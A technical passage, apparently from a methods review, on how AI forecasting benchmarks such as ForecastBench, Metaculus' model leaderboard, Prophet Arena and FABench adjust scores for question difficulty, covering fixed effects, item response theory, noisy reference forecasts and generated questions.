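According to Dominus, ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate question difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. This limits how much ageing models distort the estimates. The model stays on the leaderboard based on its earlier forecasts.

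The rule removes links by dropping old models, and some models would serve as links only briefly. Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, and Murphy lists its cutoff as January 2025, so under this rule it would have contributed for about a month. A stricter limit would let less ageing into the comparison but leave less direct overlap between old and new models, so comparing them would require longer chains of links.

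New models also appear on the leaderboard only 50 days after they first take part. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. Rounds run every fortnight, so a model has entered about four by then, and the first has resolved at the 7-day and 30-day horizons but not at 90 days. Bastani and colleagues chose 50 days because their analysis showed that a reliable estimate of a model's performance requires around that many days of forecasts.

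Dominus summarises that analysis, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger published in their technical report *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*. After 50 days, the stability of market rankings (presumably their correlation with later rankings) levels off at around 0.8 to 0.9, and about 70% of the top quarter stay in the top quarter, compared with 25% by chance. Fifty days is therefore long enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but the order of the first few places is much less reliable.

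Dominus reports that a model must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on ForecastBench, which fills in any missing forecasts with 50%. A 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, so on an easy question with an effect of 0.02, it scores 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23 worse than the question effect. If a model met the 95% minimum and all its missing forecasts were on such questions, its average would be up to 0.0115 worse than if it had matched the question effects. The regression adjusts for question difficulty, but it can't recover the forecasts the model would have made.

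Bastani and colleagues say that the adjusted score allows a fair comparison between any two forecasters, even if they answered completely different questions, but they warn later in the article that confidence in the ranking falls as the overlap in questions shrinks. GPT-4.5, for instance, is connected to the 2024 superforecasters only through other models.

Other researchers can't easily apply the method to a new question set because it needs scores from many forecasters on each question. Murphy gives this as a reason for comparing systems in pairs on shared questions. A paired comparison needs only two forecasters and makes no assumption about how their skill changed between rounds, but it is impossible if they answered no questions in common.

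### The Forecasting Research Institute's simulation

Nobody knows a forecaster's true skill on real questions, so an analyst can't check directly whether an adjustment recovers it. In a simulation, the analyst can set each artificial forecaster's skill, give the forecasters different questions, and compare the ranking from each score with the true ranking.

The technical report by Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger includes such a simulation. Dominus gives its results as Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree and equal 1 when they are identical. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the score ranks two randomly chosen forecasters correctly, assuming skill and scores roughly follow a bell curve.

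| Score | Correlation with true ranking | Chance of ordering a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 | 87% |
| Peer score | 0.81 | 81% |
| Absolute Brier skill score | 0.78 | 79% |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 | 73% |

Making some adjustment for difficulty brings the biggest gain. Switching from the raw score to the peer score removes about 8 of the 27 mistakes in every 100 pairs, and switching from there to the adjusted score removes another 6. The second improvement makes sense, since peer scores don't account for differences in the strength of the field.

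The simulation allowed a market's difficulty estimate to differ from how hard the forecasters found a question. In some scenarios the artificial forecasters got questions where this difference was above the median, and in others they got questions where it was below. This is a useful test for ForecastBench because its market adjustment works badly if a question that is hard for traders is easy for language models.

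The method's designers tested it themselves, though, in a simulation they built. The exact figures depend on how much question difficulty and forecaster skill varied. A simulation in which each forecaster's skill stays constant would also favour two-way fixed effects, because it leaves out ageing models, one of the main threats to that method. Dominus's summary mentions no scenario with ageing.

### Metaculus' model leaderboard

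Metaculus also compares models released at different times. Separately from its bot tournaments, it runs the major models on most of its open questions. Each model gets the same simple prompt and usually the same news search service, AskNews, so differences in performance should come mainly from the models.

Metaculus combines head-to-head scores between models into a single skill score for each model. A standard method, least squares, chooses the skill scores whose differences best match the average head-to-head results. Suppose model X beats GPT-4o by 10 points on the questions they share, Y beats X by 5, and Y beats GPT-4o by 12. Y's lead over GPT-4o is then 15 points when calculated through X, but 12 when compared directly. If all three comparisons have equal weight, least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly, putting X 9 points ahead of GPT-4o and Y 13 points ahead.

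Comparing models by their head-to-head scores is closely related to two-way fixed effects, because a head-to-head score cancels the question effect. If every model answered every question, both methods would give the same gaps between models from the same scores. When the models' question sets only partly overlap, the two methods can weight the questions differently.

Metaculus sets GPT-4o's score to zero by convention, like setting B's effect to zero. It chose GPT-4o because the GPT-4o bot had made the most forecasts as of February 2025. Higher scores are better here, and Metaculus describes the scale as roughly comparable to tournament peer scores.

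The leaderboard counts only forecasts that a model made within a year of its first one. This rule handles ageing more strictly than ForecastBench's, because it also removes the later forecasts from the model's own score. But it means that the newest models' counted forecasts don't overlap in time with those of GPT-4o, the zero point. GPT-4o was already forecasting in the third quarter of 2024, so its counted forecasts should have ended by autumn 2025, before Claude Opus 4.5 came out that November. The score of Claude Opus 4.5 relative to GPT-4o must then depend on models that overlapped with both, or on a longer chain of overlapping models.

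In one version of Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, which listed no OpenAI model newer than GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 led the models with 19.5 points, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 18.0 and GPT 5.1 High with 16.1. Five OpenAI entries scored between 13.4 and 13.7, but their order means very little, because even the winner of the spring 2026 bot tournament, with 288 scored questions, had a standard error of about 2 points.

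The page also shows two human scores, apparently 36.0 for the Pros and 22.4 for the Metaculus community. The Pros' score is consistent with Metaculus' statement that the best model trailed them by about 16 points. Unlike the models' scores, the human scores cover every question that both humans and bots have forecast since the first model began forecasting. They can therefore change as new questions resolve, and they average together earlier and later forecasts even if the humans improved over time.

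The 16-point gap is much larger than the Pros' lead of 1.25 in spring 2026, but that lead was over a team of custom bots rather than single models with a basic prompt. In autumn 2025, the five best custom bots beat simple bots running the same models by 5 to 11 points per question, according to Metaculus. The rest of the difference could come from combining bots, newer models and the different questions.

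Putting all the models on one scale also lets Metaculus estimate a trend. The best models had been gaining about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would match the Pros around June 2027. If ageing links had inflated the trend by 0.1 points a month, closing the gap would take about two months longer.

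## When difficulty affects some forecasters more than others

Two-way fixed effects and the market adjustment both subtract the same number from every forecaster's score on a given question. When forecasters answer different questions, this is fair only if a harder question worsens every forecaster's score by the same amount, an assumption statisticians call additivity. If one forecaster is 0.03 ahead of another on easy questions, it should also be about 0.03 ahead on hard ones.

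There is little reason to expect Brier scores to behave this way. Suppose the market price is 2% and the true probability is 5%. The price's error adds only 0.03² = 0.0009 to the market's expected score, so even a forecaster who knows the true probability gains almost nothing. A bad forecaster can still lose a lot, since answering 50% scores 0.23 worse than a correct price of 2%. At a price of 50%, answering 50% loses nothing to the market, and a forecaster who knows that the true probability is 70% gains 0.04. Good forecasters therefore gain most of their lead on uncertain questions, while bad ones fall behind mostly on near-certain questions.

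### How the ranking can reverse

In the table, both forecasters match the market on near-certain questions and beat it on uncertain ones. The strong forecaster beats it by a wider margin but happens to answer mostly near-certain questions.

| | Brier score, near-certain questions | Brier score, uncertain questions | Questions answered | Average adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.02 | 0.24 | All | 0 |
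| Strong forecaster | 0.02 | 0.19 | 80 near-certain, 20 uncertain | −0.010 |
| Weaker forecaster | 0.02 | 0.21 | 20 near-certain, 80 uncertain | −0.024 |

The weaker forecaster ranks higher, although it is no better on either kind of question. A two-way fixed effects regression with the market as the only link would give the same result. More questions wouldn't help, because the error comes from the mix of questions, not chance.

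Scoring both forecasters on the same mix of questions fixes the problem. With equal weight on the two kinds of question, the strong forecaster scores −0.025 and the weaker one −0.015. But the analyst has to know which kinds of question matter, and each forecaster must have answered enough of each kind.

A better reference forecast can't correct for difficulty that affects some forecasters more than others. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* shows that fitting two-way fixed effects to scores relative to the market gives the same ranking as fitting them to raw Brier scores, because the question effect absorbs the market's error.

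### Evidence from 423,396 market forecasts

Dominus tested additivity on 423,396 resolved forecasts from ForecastBench's market questions. If additivity held, the average forecaster's Brier score would be 0.1 higher on questions where the market's squared error was 0.1 higher. It was about 0.067 higher. Dominus calls the ratio of the two increases the pass-through and calculates it as the covariance between the two scores divided by the variance of the market's score, which gives 0.0147/0.0218 = 0.674.

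Regressing the adjusted score on the market's error gives a coefficient of −0.326, which could be mistaken for a separate and striking finding that forecasters gain on the market as questions get harder. But the adjusted score is the Brier score minus the market's error, so the market's error appears on both sides of the regression. This subtracts 1 from the coefficient whatever the forecasters do:

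coefficient = pass-through − 1 = 0.674 − 1 = −0.326.

A program that always answered 50% would have a coefficient of −1, because its Brier score is the same on every question, and one that copied the due-date price would have a coefficient of 0.

Even the pass-through partly reflects something other than difficulty, because forecasts less extreme than the market price lower it. Suppose the market price is 10% on every question and a forecaster always says 20%. When an event happens, the market scores 0.81 and the forecaster 0.64. When it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.04. The market's error differs by 0.80 between the two cases and the forecaster's by 0.60, so the pass-through is 0.75, even though all the questions looked equally hard beforehand.

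Dominus's other check avoids this problem because it groups questions by how far the market price was from 50%, which is known before the outcome. The average forecaster did best relative to the market where the price was closest to 50%. This relative score differed by 0.035 between the questions where the market was most and least certain, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. An entry's mix of questions alone could therefore move it a long way up or down the leaderboard.

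In Dominus's test of 527 entries, 90 weren't significantly worse than the market, and the gap among those 90 was only 0.013. This fits the arithmetic above, since an entry that loses badly on near-certain questions is unlikely to be among the 90. Some of the 90 may be there only because they had too few questions for the test to show that they were worse.

Dominus used the profile of these 90 entries to check whether the superforecasters had benefited from an easy mix of questions. Their 57 resolved questions included a smaller share of near-certain ones than the full pool and a larger share in the middle groups. Reweighting the profile to match their mix changed the expected adjusted score by only 0.0006, and the mix had slightly hurt them. Correcting for it would improve their score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

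The effect is small because strong forecasters' results vary little with the price and the excess in the middle groups nearly cancels the shortage of near-certain questions. With a gap of 0.013, moving a quarter of the questions from one extreme group to the other would change the score by only about 0.003, compared with about 0.009 for an average entry. However, the check covers only differences in price. Two questions priced at 30% can differ in how much research or specialist knowledge helps, and half of the questions are in a single near-certain group.

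### Difficulty and discrimination

Reweighting requires the analyst to choose the groups. Item response theory instead estimates from the results how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. A common version gives every question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and every candidate an ability θ:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. The discrimination sets how quickly that chance rises with ability.

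| Question | Weak candidate (θ = −1) | Strong candidate (θ = 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0, discrimination 2 | 12% | 88% | 76 points |
| Difficulty 0, discrimination 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Difficulty −3, discrimination 2 | 98% | Almost 100% | 2 points |

Nearly everyone answers the easy question in the last row correctly, so it provides little information about these two candidates despite its high discrimination. The model accounts for the kind of tie that made the subtraction misleading in the earlier example.

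Exam answers are right or wrong, but forecasts are probabilities. Two groups of researchers adapted the theory to forecasting, and both tested their models on data from the Good Judgment Project.

### A model of the probabilities themselves

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, start with the probability that a person gave to the actual outcome. They convert it to a scale without limits, on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Their model is then

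converted forecast = question's easiness + λ × person's ability + error.

The number λ measures how much ability helps on a given question, and the question's discrimination is λ relative to the typical size of the error. If λ were the same for every question, the model would be additive on the converted scale. A question's easiness also changes with time, so someone forecasting three months ahead isn't judged as if the deadline were tomorrow. All but one of the questions became easier as they approached resolution.

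The researchers fitted the model to 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 two-option questions between 2011 and 2013. They hid 30% of the forecasts and predicted them from the rest. The model explained 43% of the variation in the hidden forecasts, compared with 15% for a model with only question effects and 5% for one with only forecaster effects. The researchers didn't test a model that added the two effects together, which might have explained about 20%. Some of the improvement beyond that must come from the model's use of timing, so the result doesn't show how much discrimination contributes.

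They also tested how well ten forecasts reveal a person's skill. Over 20 random splits of the data, they estimated ability from ten of each person's forecasts and again from 66 others. The two ability estimates had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for standardised Brier scores and 0.48 for raw ones. The model's estimates were therefore more consistent, but the test compared each measure only with itself, so it doesn't show which measure best predicts who will have the best Brier score later.

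The ability estimate also isn't proper, as Merkle and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on a weighted sum of the converted forecasts, so forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the converted value of their forecast. That is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.82 for one of 98%, and it keeps rising as the forecast approaches 100%. The person with the highest estimated ability made many extreme forecasts, including on the hardest questions, and was usually right. The researchers found this treatment of bold forecasters appealing, but the ability estimate would be a poor target for training an AI system.

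### A model tied to the Brier score

*An IRT forecasting model*, by Bo and colleagues, avoids much of this problem by modelling the score that the tournament used. It rounds each forecast to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, which leaves six possible Brier scores on a yes/no question. The chance that a forecaster gets the score s is proportional to

exp[a(1 − s)(θ − b − ρ)],

where θ is the forecaster's expertise, a and b are the question's discrimination and difficulty, and ρ is a correction for each of the six scores that is the same on every question.

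If we ignore ρ and a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a forecaster with an expertise of 1 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to get a perfect score of 0 as the worst score of 1. With a discrimination of 0.5, the same forecaster is only about 1.6 times as likely.

Expertise appears in the formula only multiplied by a(1 − s), so a forecaster's estimated expertise depends on its results only through a sum of its Brier scores, each weighted by the question's discrimination. Unlike subtraction, this weighting can change the ranking even when everyone answered the same questions. Estimated discrimination ranged from 0.04 to 10.43 across 157 questions, so the most heavily weighted question counted about 260 times as much as the least.

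Bo and colleagues fitted the model to 241 frequent forecasters, 91 of them superforecasters. The average superforecaster was 2.09 standard deviations ahead of the other forecasters on estimated expertise and 1.55 ahead on the raw Brier score. In a larger sample of 393 people, the gaps were 2.17 and 1.56. These results are encouraging, but the Good Judgment Project had chosen the superforecasters for their Brier scores in the same years, so the comparison partly tested whether the model could recover a known selection.

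A better test is how well each measure predicts later performance. For 130 people who continued into the tournament's fourth year, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in that year's Brier scores each earlier measure explained.

| Measure from the first three years | Variation explained in fourth-year Brier scores |
|---|---|
| Raw Brier score | 37% |
| Expertise from Bo and colleagues' model | 39% |
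| Ability from Merkle and colleagues' model | 7% |
| All three together | 42% |

The gain over the raw Brier score is two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 130 people. Merkle and colleagues' ability estimates were consistent in their own test but predicted later Brier scores badly here, which is less surprising given how lightly their model penalises confident mistakes. Neither study compared its model with two-way fixed effects, so the human data don't show that discrimination improves on a simple difficulty adjustment.

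Weighting by discrimination can also weaken the incentive to forecast honestly, even though the Brier score is proper. The 22 questions that the model fitted poorly had an average discrimination of only 0.3, compared with 2.29 for all questions. Most of the ones the researchers could classify had resolved against the status quo. Bo and colleagues see the low weight on these questions as an advantage, because a shock that nobody could foresee is weak evidence of skill. But it means that the weight can depend on the outcome, as it does in the standardised Brier score. If a question counted a quarter as much whenever an unlikely event happened, a forecaster who believed the event had a 10% chance would get the best expected score by forecasting about 3%.

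### What the models cost

A two-way fixed effects regression estimates one number for each question. Bo and colleagues' model estimates two per question, plus the six corrections. In all, it estimated 887 numbers for 393 people and 244 questions. Merkle and colleagues' model estimates four per question.

Discrimination is especially hard to estimate. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues applied item response theory to numeric forecasts from 1,194 people on 32 questions. When they checked whether the questions' estimates stayed stable over a month, they fixed every question's discrimination at 1 because estimating it stably would have required a larger sample.

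AI benchmarks have far fewer forecasters per question. The ForecastBench data in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* contain about 50 model configurations per round on average, many of them the same model with different prompts. The usual item response models also treat forecasters' errors as independent once ability and the question's properties are known. If ten versions of one model make the same lucky guess, the question may appear to be very good at identifying skill.

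Exam boards can try out a question on one group and reuse it with another, but a forecasting question expires once its answer is known. The analyst therefore usually has to estimate the question's discrimination from the same forecasts being scored. Merkle and colleagues suggest giving new forecasters practice questions that everyone else has answered. That could work for people, but a new language model may have learned the answers in training.

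Both models also represent skill as a single number. Li (2025), in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, imagines one LLM that is better at forecasting sport and another that is better at finance. A single number can't represent this, because the forecaster with the higher number is expected to do better on every question. Merkle and colleagues discuss adding more abilities, but each one makes the model harder to fit.

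Missing answers are less of a problem if forecasters don't choose questions to their advantage. Bo and colleagues simulated 300 forecasters and removed 80% of their answers. The correlation between estimated and true expertise fell from 0.97 to 0.88 when the answers were removed at random, and to 0.85 when removal depended on expertise. But they generated the data from their own model and didn't simulate forecasters who pick the topics they know best.

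### Use in AI forecasting benchmarks

Prophet Arena comes closest to using these models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a benchmark that gives every language model the same news and market prices for questions from live prediction markets. Li, a member of the Prophet Arena team, explains that the benchmark offers an item response score adapted from Bo and colleagues' model. Its software sorts scores into six groups by default, the same number Bo and colleagues used.

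Users can rank models by estimated ability or by a Brier score weighted by discrimination. Li reports that the two agree closely, but this is weak support for either because both come from the same fitted model. The ordinary Brier score was still the default in August 2025, and the team thought they might switch to the weighted version once they had enough questions and models. In October, Yang and colleagues still listed the Brier score, calibration and market returns as the benchmark's main measures.

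ForecastBench and Metaculus don't estimate discrimination, but item response theory is used elsewhere in AI testing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), for example, applies it to problems whose answers can be marked right or wrong and which can be reused for every new model.

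## When the reference forecast is noisy or does not exist

Subtracting a reference forecast's score also adds the reference's errors to the result. A panel of three people gives a less reliable forecast than a panel of sixteen, and a market with few traders may be several points off. Many of the questions researchers now write for AI forecasters have no human forecast.

### Noise from a small panel

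Suppose that each member of a human panel gives the true probability p plus an independent error with standard deviation s. The average of k members' forecasts has an error variance of s²/k, so

panel's expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + s²/k.

The table uses s = 0.12, so a typical member is off by about 12 percentage points. The last column compares each panel with an AI whose errors add 0.003 to its expected score.

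| Panel members | Noise added to the panel's score | AI's score minus panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0048 | −0.0018 |
| 8 | 0.0018 | +0.0012 |
| 16 | 0.0009 | +0.0021 |

The same AI beats the panel of three and loses to the other two panels. The win shows only that the AI forecasts better than the average of three people's forecasts. Adding five more people of the same kind reverses the result, so it would be wrong to conclude that the AI has better judgement than such people.

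These panel sizes are realistic. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that ForecastBench's superforecaster panel had at least three people per question and about eight on average, while Good Judgment's own projects typically use 16 or more. Uneven panel sizes increase the average noise. If half the questions had three forecasters and half had 13, the average noise would be 0.0030, compared with 0.0018 if every question had eight.

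ForecastBench also uses the panel's median rather than its mean. For panels of three or eight with bell-shaped errors, the median has about a third more noise than the mean, although a single extreme forecast affects it less.

Noise in the reference cancels when two AIs answer the same questions, but not when they answer different ones. If one AI's questions had panels of three and another's had panels of sixteen, the first would gain 0.0039 without forecasting any better. That equals about three months of progress at the rate Bastani and colleagues estimated. It also exceeds some gaps between AI forecasters. On about 1,900 questions, FutureSearch found a difference of 0.0005 between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, though its own system led the best single model by 0.010.

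All of this assumes that panel members make independent errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because they read the same news, the added error is 0.0077 for three people, 0.0056 for eight and 0.0050 for sixteen. Adding more people cannot reduce it below 0.0043.

### Thin markets and old prices

A market price can be wrong because few people trade or because traders have little to gain from correcting it. Of ForecastBench's four sources of market questions, only Polymarket is a real-money market. Manifold's users trade mainly with play money, and Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative collect forecasts without any trading. ForecastBench nevertheless subtracts the full squared error of each source's forecast. If one platform's prices had an extra independent error of 5 percentage points, an entrant would gain 0.0025 per question from that platform.

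The evidence on how market accuracy varies with platform and trading volume is indirect. Dominus's accuracy figures for ForecastBench prices pool all four platforms, so they can't show whether Manifold is less accurate than Polymarket. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) cites one study in which language models trailed heavily traded markets and another in which they beat a market only shortly after it opened. This fits the idea that a new market, where few people have traded, is easier to beat. However, the studies used different models and questions, and a market that has just opened is also further from its outcome.

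An old price can add more error than a small panel does. The ten-day-old price that ForecastBench shows to forecasters has a Brier score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price. In the example above, a panel of two would add about as much noise. The gap corresponds to a typical price movement of about 9 percentage points in ten days, though a few large jumps probably account for much of it.

One solution is to compare each forecast with a reference from the same moment. Yang and colleagues treat Prophet Arena's market price as a measure of predictability that changes over time, since the same event may be uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled on the day. They also exclude forecasts made within three hours of resolution, when having the latest information matters more than reasoning well.

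*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, uses a moving reference that doesn't require a market. It subtracts the Brier score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts, each from a different person. Those forecasts might all come from the last hour on a busy question but go back weeks on a quiet one, where the newest forecaster would gain from recent news as well as skill.

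### References close to 0 or 100%

Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%. An error of a given size in the reference raises its expected Brier score by the same amount at any probability, but raises its expected log loss much more near 0 or 100%. If the reference is equally likely to be three points too high or too low, its log loss rises by an average of about 0.0018 when the true probability is 50% and 0.0116 when it is 5%.

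Noise in the reference forecast distorts scores mostly through a few surprising outcomes. Suppose the median Pro forecast on one Metaculus question is 1%, and the event happens. If the median had been 2%, the bot team's head-to-head score would have been 69 points lower. Over the 99 questions of spring 2026, this would change the average by 0.7 points, more than half of the Pros' 1.25-point lead. The same change would alter an average Brier difference by only 0.0002.

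A forecast of exactly 0 gets a log score of minus infinity if the event happens, so an analyst has to set a minimum probability. Choosing 0.1% instead of 1% changes the score on such a question by 230 points on Metaculus' scale.

### Why one outcome doesn't measure difficulty

An unlikely outcome gives every sensible forecaster a bad score and makes a predictable question look hard. Subtracting the reference forecast's realised error cancels this shared luck, but using that error to label questions as easy or hard would confuse luck with difficulty.

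Wang and colleagues' benchmark, FABench, shows how easily this can happen. It asks AI agents 287 questions about events whose outcomes are already known, and excludes anything published after 1 July 2026 from their searches. The researchers looked for failures among questions on which the models' average Brier score was above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. With search, 87 questions (30%) met this condition.

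But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also have many such questions, because unlikely outcomes sometimes happen. The eight models' Brier scores averaged about 0.19, and a calibrated forecaster with that average would be on the wrong side of 50% at least a quarter of the time. So bad luck could explain most of the 87 questions.

The researchers did find real mistakes when they read the agents' records. For example, several models trusted a launch window relayed on social media over a newer official statement. A high score can suggest where to look for such mistakes, but it doesn't show that one occurred.

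### Reducing the error

The simplest way to reduce noise in a panel's forecast is to add members, though each new member helps less than the last. If the individual forecasts are available, an analyst can estimate the noise from their spread. For forecasts of 20%, 30% and 40%, the sample variance is 0.01, so the estimated variance of their mean is 0.01/3 ≈ 0.0033. Subtracting this from the panel's Brier score estimates how a very large panel of similar people would have scored. The correction works for the mean but not for the median, and it can't remove errors that the members share.

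Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate of question difficulty part of the way towards the average:

shrunk difficulty = average + B × (estimated difficulty − average),

where B is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between questions. Suppose real difficulty has a variance of 0.01. If four forecasters answered each question, and their scores have an unexplained variance of 0.01, the noise in each estimate is 0.01/4 = 0.0025. B is then 0.01/0.0125 = 0.8, so a question that looks 0.20 harder than average counts as only 0.16 harder.

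Shrinkage makes estimates for single questions more accurate but leaves part of any difference between question sets uncorrected. If one AI's questions are 0.05 harder on average, a B of 0.8 corrects for only 0.04. Shrinking towards the average for similar questions, such as those with the same source and forecast horizon, would reduce this problem.

Giving the reference a weight below 1 has a similar drawback. With a weight of 0.7, the unfair gain from having a panel of three instead of sixteen falls from 0.0039 to 0.0027, but 30% of the irreducible difficulty stays in the score. If the two question sets differ in difficulty by 0.020, that leaves a bias of 0.006, five times the 0.0012 reduction in the unfair gain. A lower weight is therefore better suited to reducing variance on similar question sets than to comparing AIs that were scored on very different ones.

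A final step is to make the confidence interval reflect the choice of panel members. Dominus's interval for the superforecasters comes from resampling their questions while keeping their median forecasts fixed. This captures errors that vary independently from question to question, but misses habits that affect a person's forecasts on many questions, such as always expecting things to stay the same.

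To include them, an analyst would resample people as well as questions. Each round would draw new questions and new panel members, both with repeats allowed, and recalculate the panel's forecast on every question. If a person is drawn twice, all of that person's forecasts count twice. If a question has only three forecasters, some rounds will draw none of them, leaving the question without a panel forecast.

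Resampling people also makes the panel look worse than it was, because drawing the same person more than once reduces the panel's effective size. For a panel of three whose members have independent errors of 12 percentage points, this adds about 0.0032 to the expected Brier score, which the analyst has to subtract. Resampling people is only necessary for a claim about superforecasters in general, because the forecasts are fixed if the claim is about these particular 39 people.

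### Automatically generated questions

Writing questions by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use AI to do it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch that turned 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 draft questions. AI agents then checked whether each question was clear, worth forecasting and possible to resolve. None of the 1,499 questions that passed came with a crowd forecast.

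FABench matched only 54 of its 287 questions to Polymarket contracts, so the rest have no market price. On the matched questions, six models with search scored between 1.8 Brier Index points below the market and 2.7 points above it. On the full set, the only reference was a constant forecast of 50%, which doesn't adjust for difficulty.

Automatic resolution can also introduce errors in the outcomes. An expert checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' questions and found two with the wrong yes/no answer and two that the system should have cancelled. They estimate an error rate of about 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

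Wrong outcomes weaken the incentive to report true beliefs. If a share ε of outcomes is recorded the wrong way round, a forecaster who believes p gets the best expected score by reporting

ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly (ε = 2%), a forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance should report about 3%. Paleka and colleagues show that, under the log score, a forecaster can then score better by keeping forecasts away from 0 and 100% than by reporting the true probability. Suppose that no event in a set happens, but the organisers mistakenly record 2% of them as having happened. A forecaster who always says 0.1% has an average log score of −0.139, while one who always says 3% has −0.100. Subtracting the reference forecast's score doesn't fix this, because it doesn't change which forecast scores best on average.

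### Four substitutes for a crowd

Without a crowd, an analyst can estimate a question's difficulty from the average score of all entrants, from how uncertain their combined forecast is, from how often similar events happen, or from the forecaster's own stated uncertainty. The table shows the average difficulty estimate each method would give for three questions. On the first two, every AI forecasts the true probability. On the third, the event has a 60% chance but every AI forecasts 10%.

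| Measure of difficulty | Coin toss | 5% event | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible difficulty, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Entrants' average Brier score | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Entropy of the AI consensus (0 to 1) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Brier score of a 29% base rate | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Forecaster's own expected score | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

All four measures rate the coin toss as harder than the 5% event, but they give different results for the question on which the AIs shared a mistake. The entrants' average makes that question look almost twice as hard as a coin toss. The entropy and the forecaster's own expected score make it look easier than a coin toss, because every AI was confident.

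### The average of all entrants

Subtracting the entrants' average score removes the effects of both question difficulty and the luck of the outcome. *Evolving with Open Worlds*, the October 2026 paper on AI forecasters that improve from their own experience, uses this adjustment for multiple-choice questions. Its average covers 23 systems, each combining one of four language models with a program that searches and reasons.

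Forecasts from 23 systems built on four models are not independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their combined forecast is only about as reliable as that of two independent systems. When the systems share a mistake, the adjustment counts the resulting error as question difficulty, so each system looks average even though it was wrong.

FABench contains a mistake of this kind. Published box-office forecasts all overestimated a film's opening, and the agents found and followed them. Better search wouldn't have helped, because the public consensus was wrong. On 28 of the benchmark's questions, no model beat a 50% forecast, with or without search. Scored against the average of the entrants, some models would still have looked good on each of those questions, unless they all tied.

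The 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics is a similar case. *Evolving with Open Worlds* lists ten forecasters' scores for predicting the winners, including the prediction market Kalshi's. Giving every candidate 0% would have scored 1.0, which is better than the best of the ten, at 1.064. The ten averaged 1.21, so six of them would have beaten the average despite doing worse than the all-0% forecast.

### Difficulty tiers from the AI consensus

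*Evolving with Open Worlds* also sorts questions into easy, medium and hard tiers, using only the forecasts and never the outcomes. For a multiple-choice question, it averages the 23 systems' probabilities for each option and calculates the entropy of the result:

difficulty = −(sum of p × ln p over the options) / ln K,

where K is the number of options. The value is 0 if the average forecast puts everything on one option, and 1 if it gives every option the same probability. For numeric questions, difficulty is the width of the systems' 90% intervals relative to the size of the numbers, with the median taken across systems. Within each question type, the third of questions with the lowest values form the easy tier and the third with the highest form the hard tier.

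The tiers don't depend on outcomes, so a question can't become hard just because something unlikely happened. But entropy measures only how uncertain the systems were as a group. If they are confident in the same wrong answer, the question may end up in the easy tier.

Averaging also hides the reason for the uncertainty. If half the systems forecast 10% and half forecast 90%, the average is 50% and the entropy is 1, the same as if they had all forecast 50%. Better judgement could help a lot in the first case and perhaps not at all in the second. The paper therefore sorts disagreement into separate tiers, based on how much the probabilities vary between systems. On a scale where 1 means that half the systems forecast 0% and half forecast 100%, the 10% and 90% forecasts would score 0.64, and unanimous forecasts of 50% would score 0.

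The tiers are also relative to the question set. A third of the questions are hard by definition, even if every system puts nearly all its probability on one answer to each question. A hard tier in one month's evaluation may be easier than a medium tier in another's. The tiers can show where a system does well within one set, but they don't provide an amount to subtract from scores when comparing different sets.

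Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers use outcomes to calculate the forecaster's error rate in each category of question, such as market prices or rankings, and then have the question writer produce more questions from the categories with the highest rates. They treat these rates as a measure of category difficulty rather than proof of bad reasoning, since a single error may reflect only the event's uncertainty.

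The resulting questions were harder for the same forecaster. Its accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, and its Brier score, which the paper sums over all options, worsened from 0.52 to 0.58. The researchers argue that the new questions weren't purely random, because the forecaster's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before. This separation measured 0.68 for both sets, where chance gives 0.5.

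This rules out pure coin tosses, but the questions could still have become less predictable for everyone. In one example, the question writer replaced a question about who would win a weightlifting final, which was nearly certain, with one about the winner's exact total. Nobody could forecast the total as reliably, so a lower score on it doesn't reveal a weakness in the forecaster.

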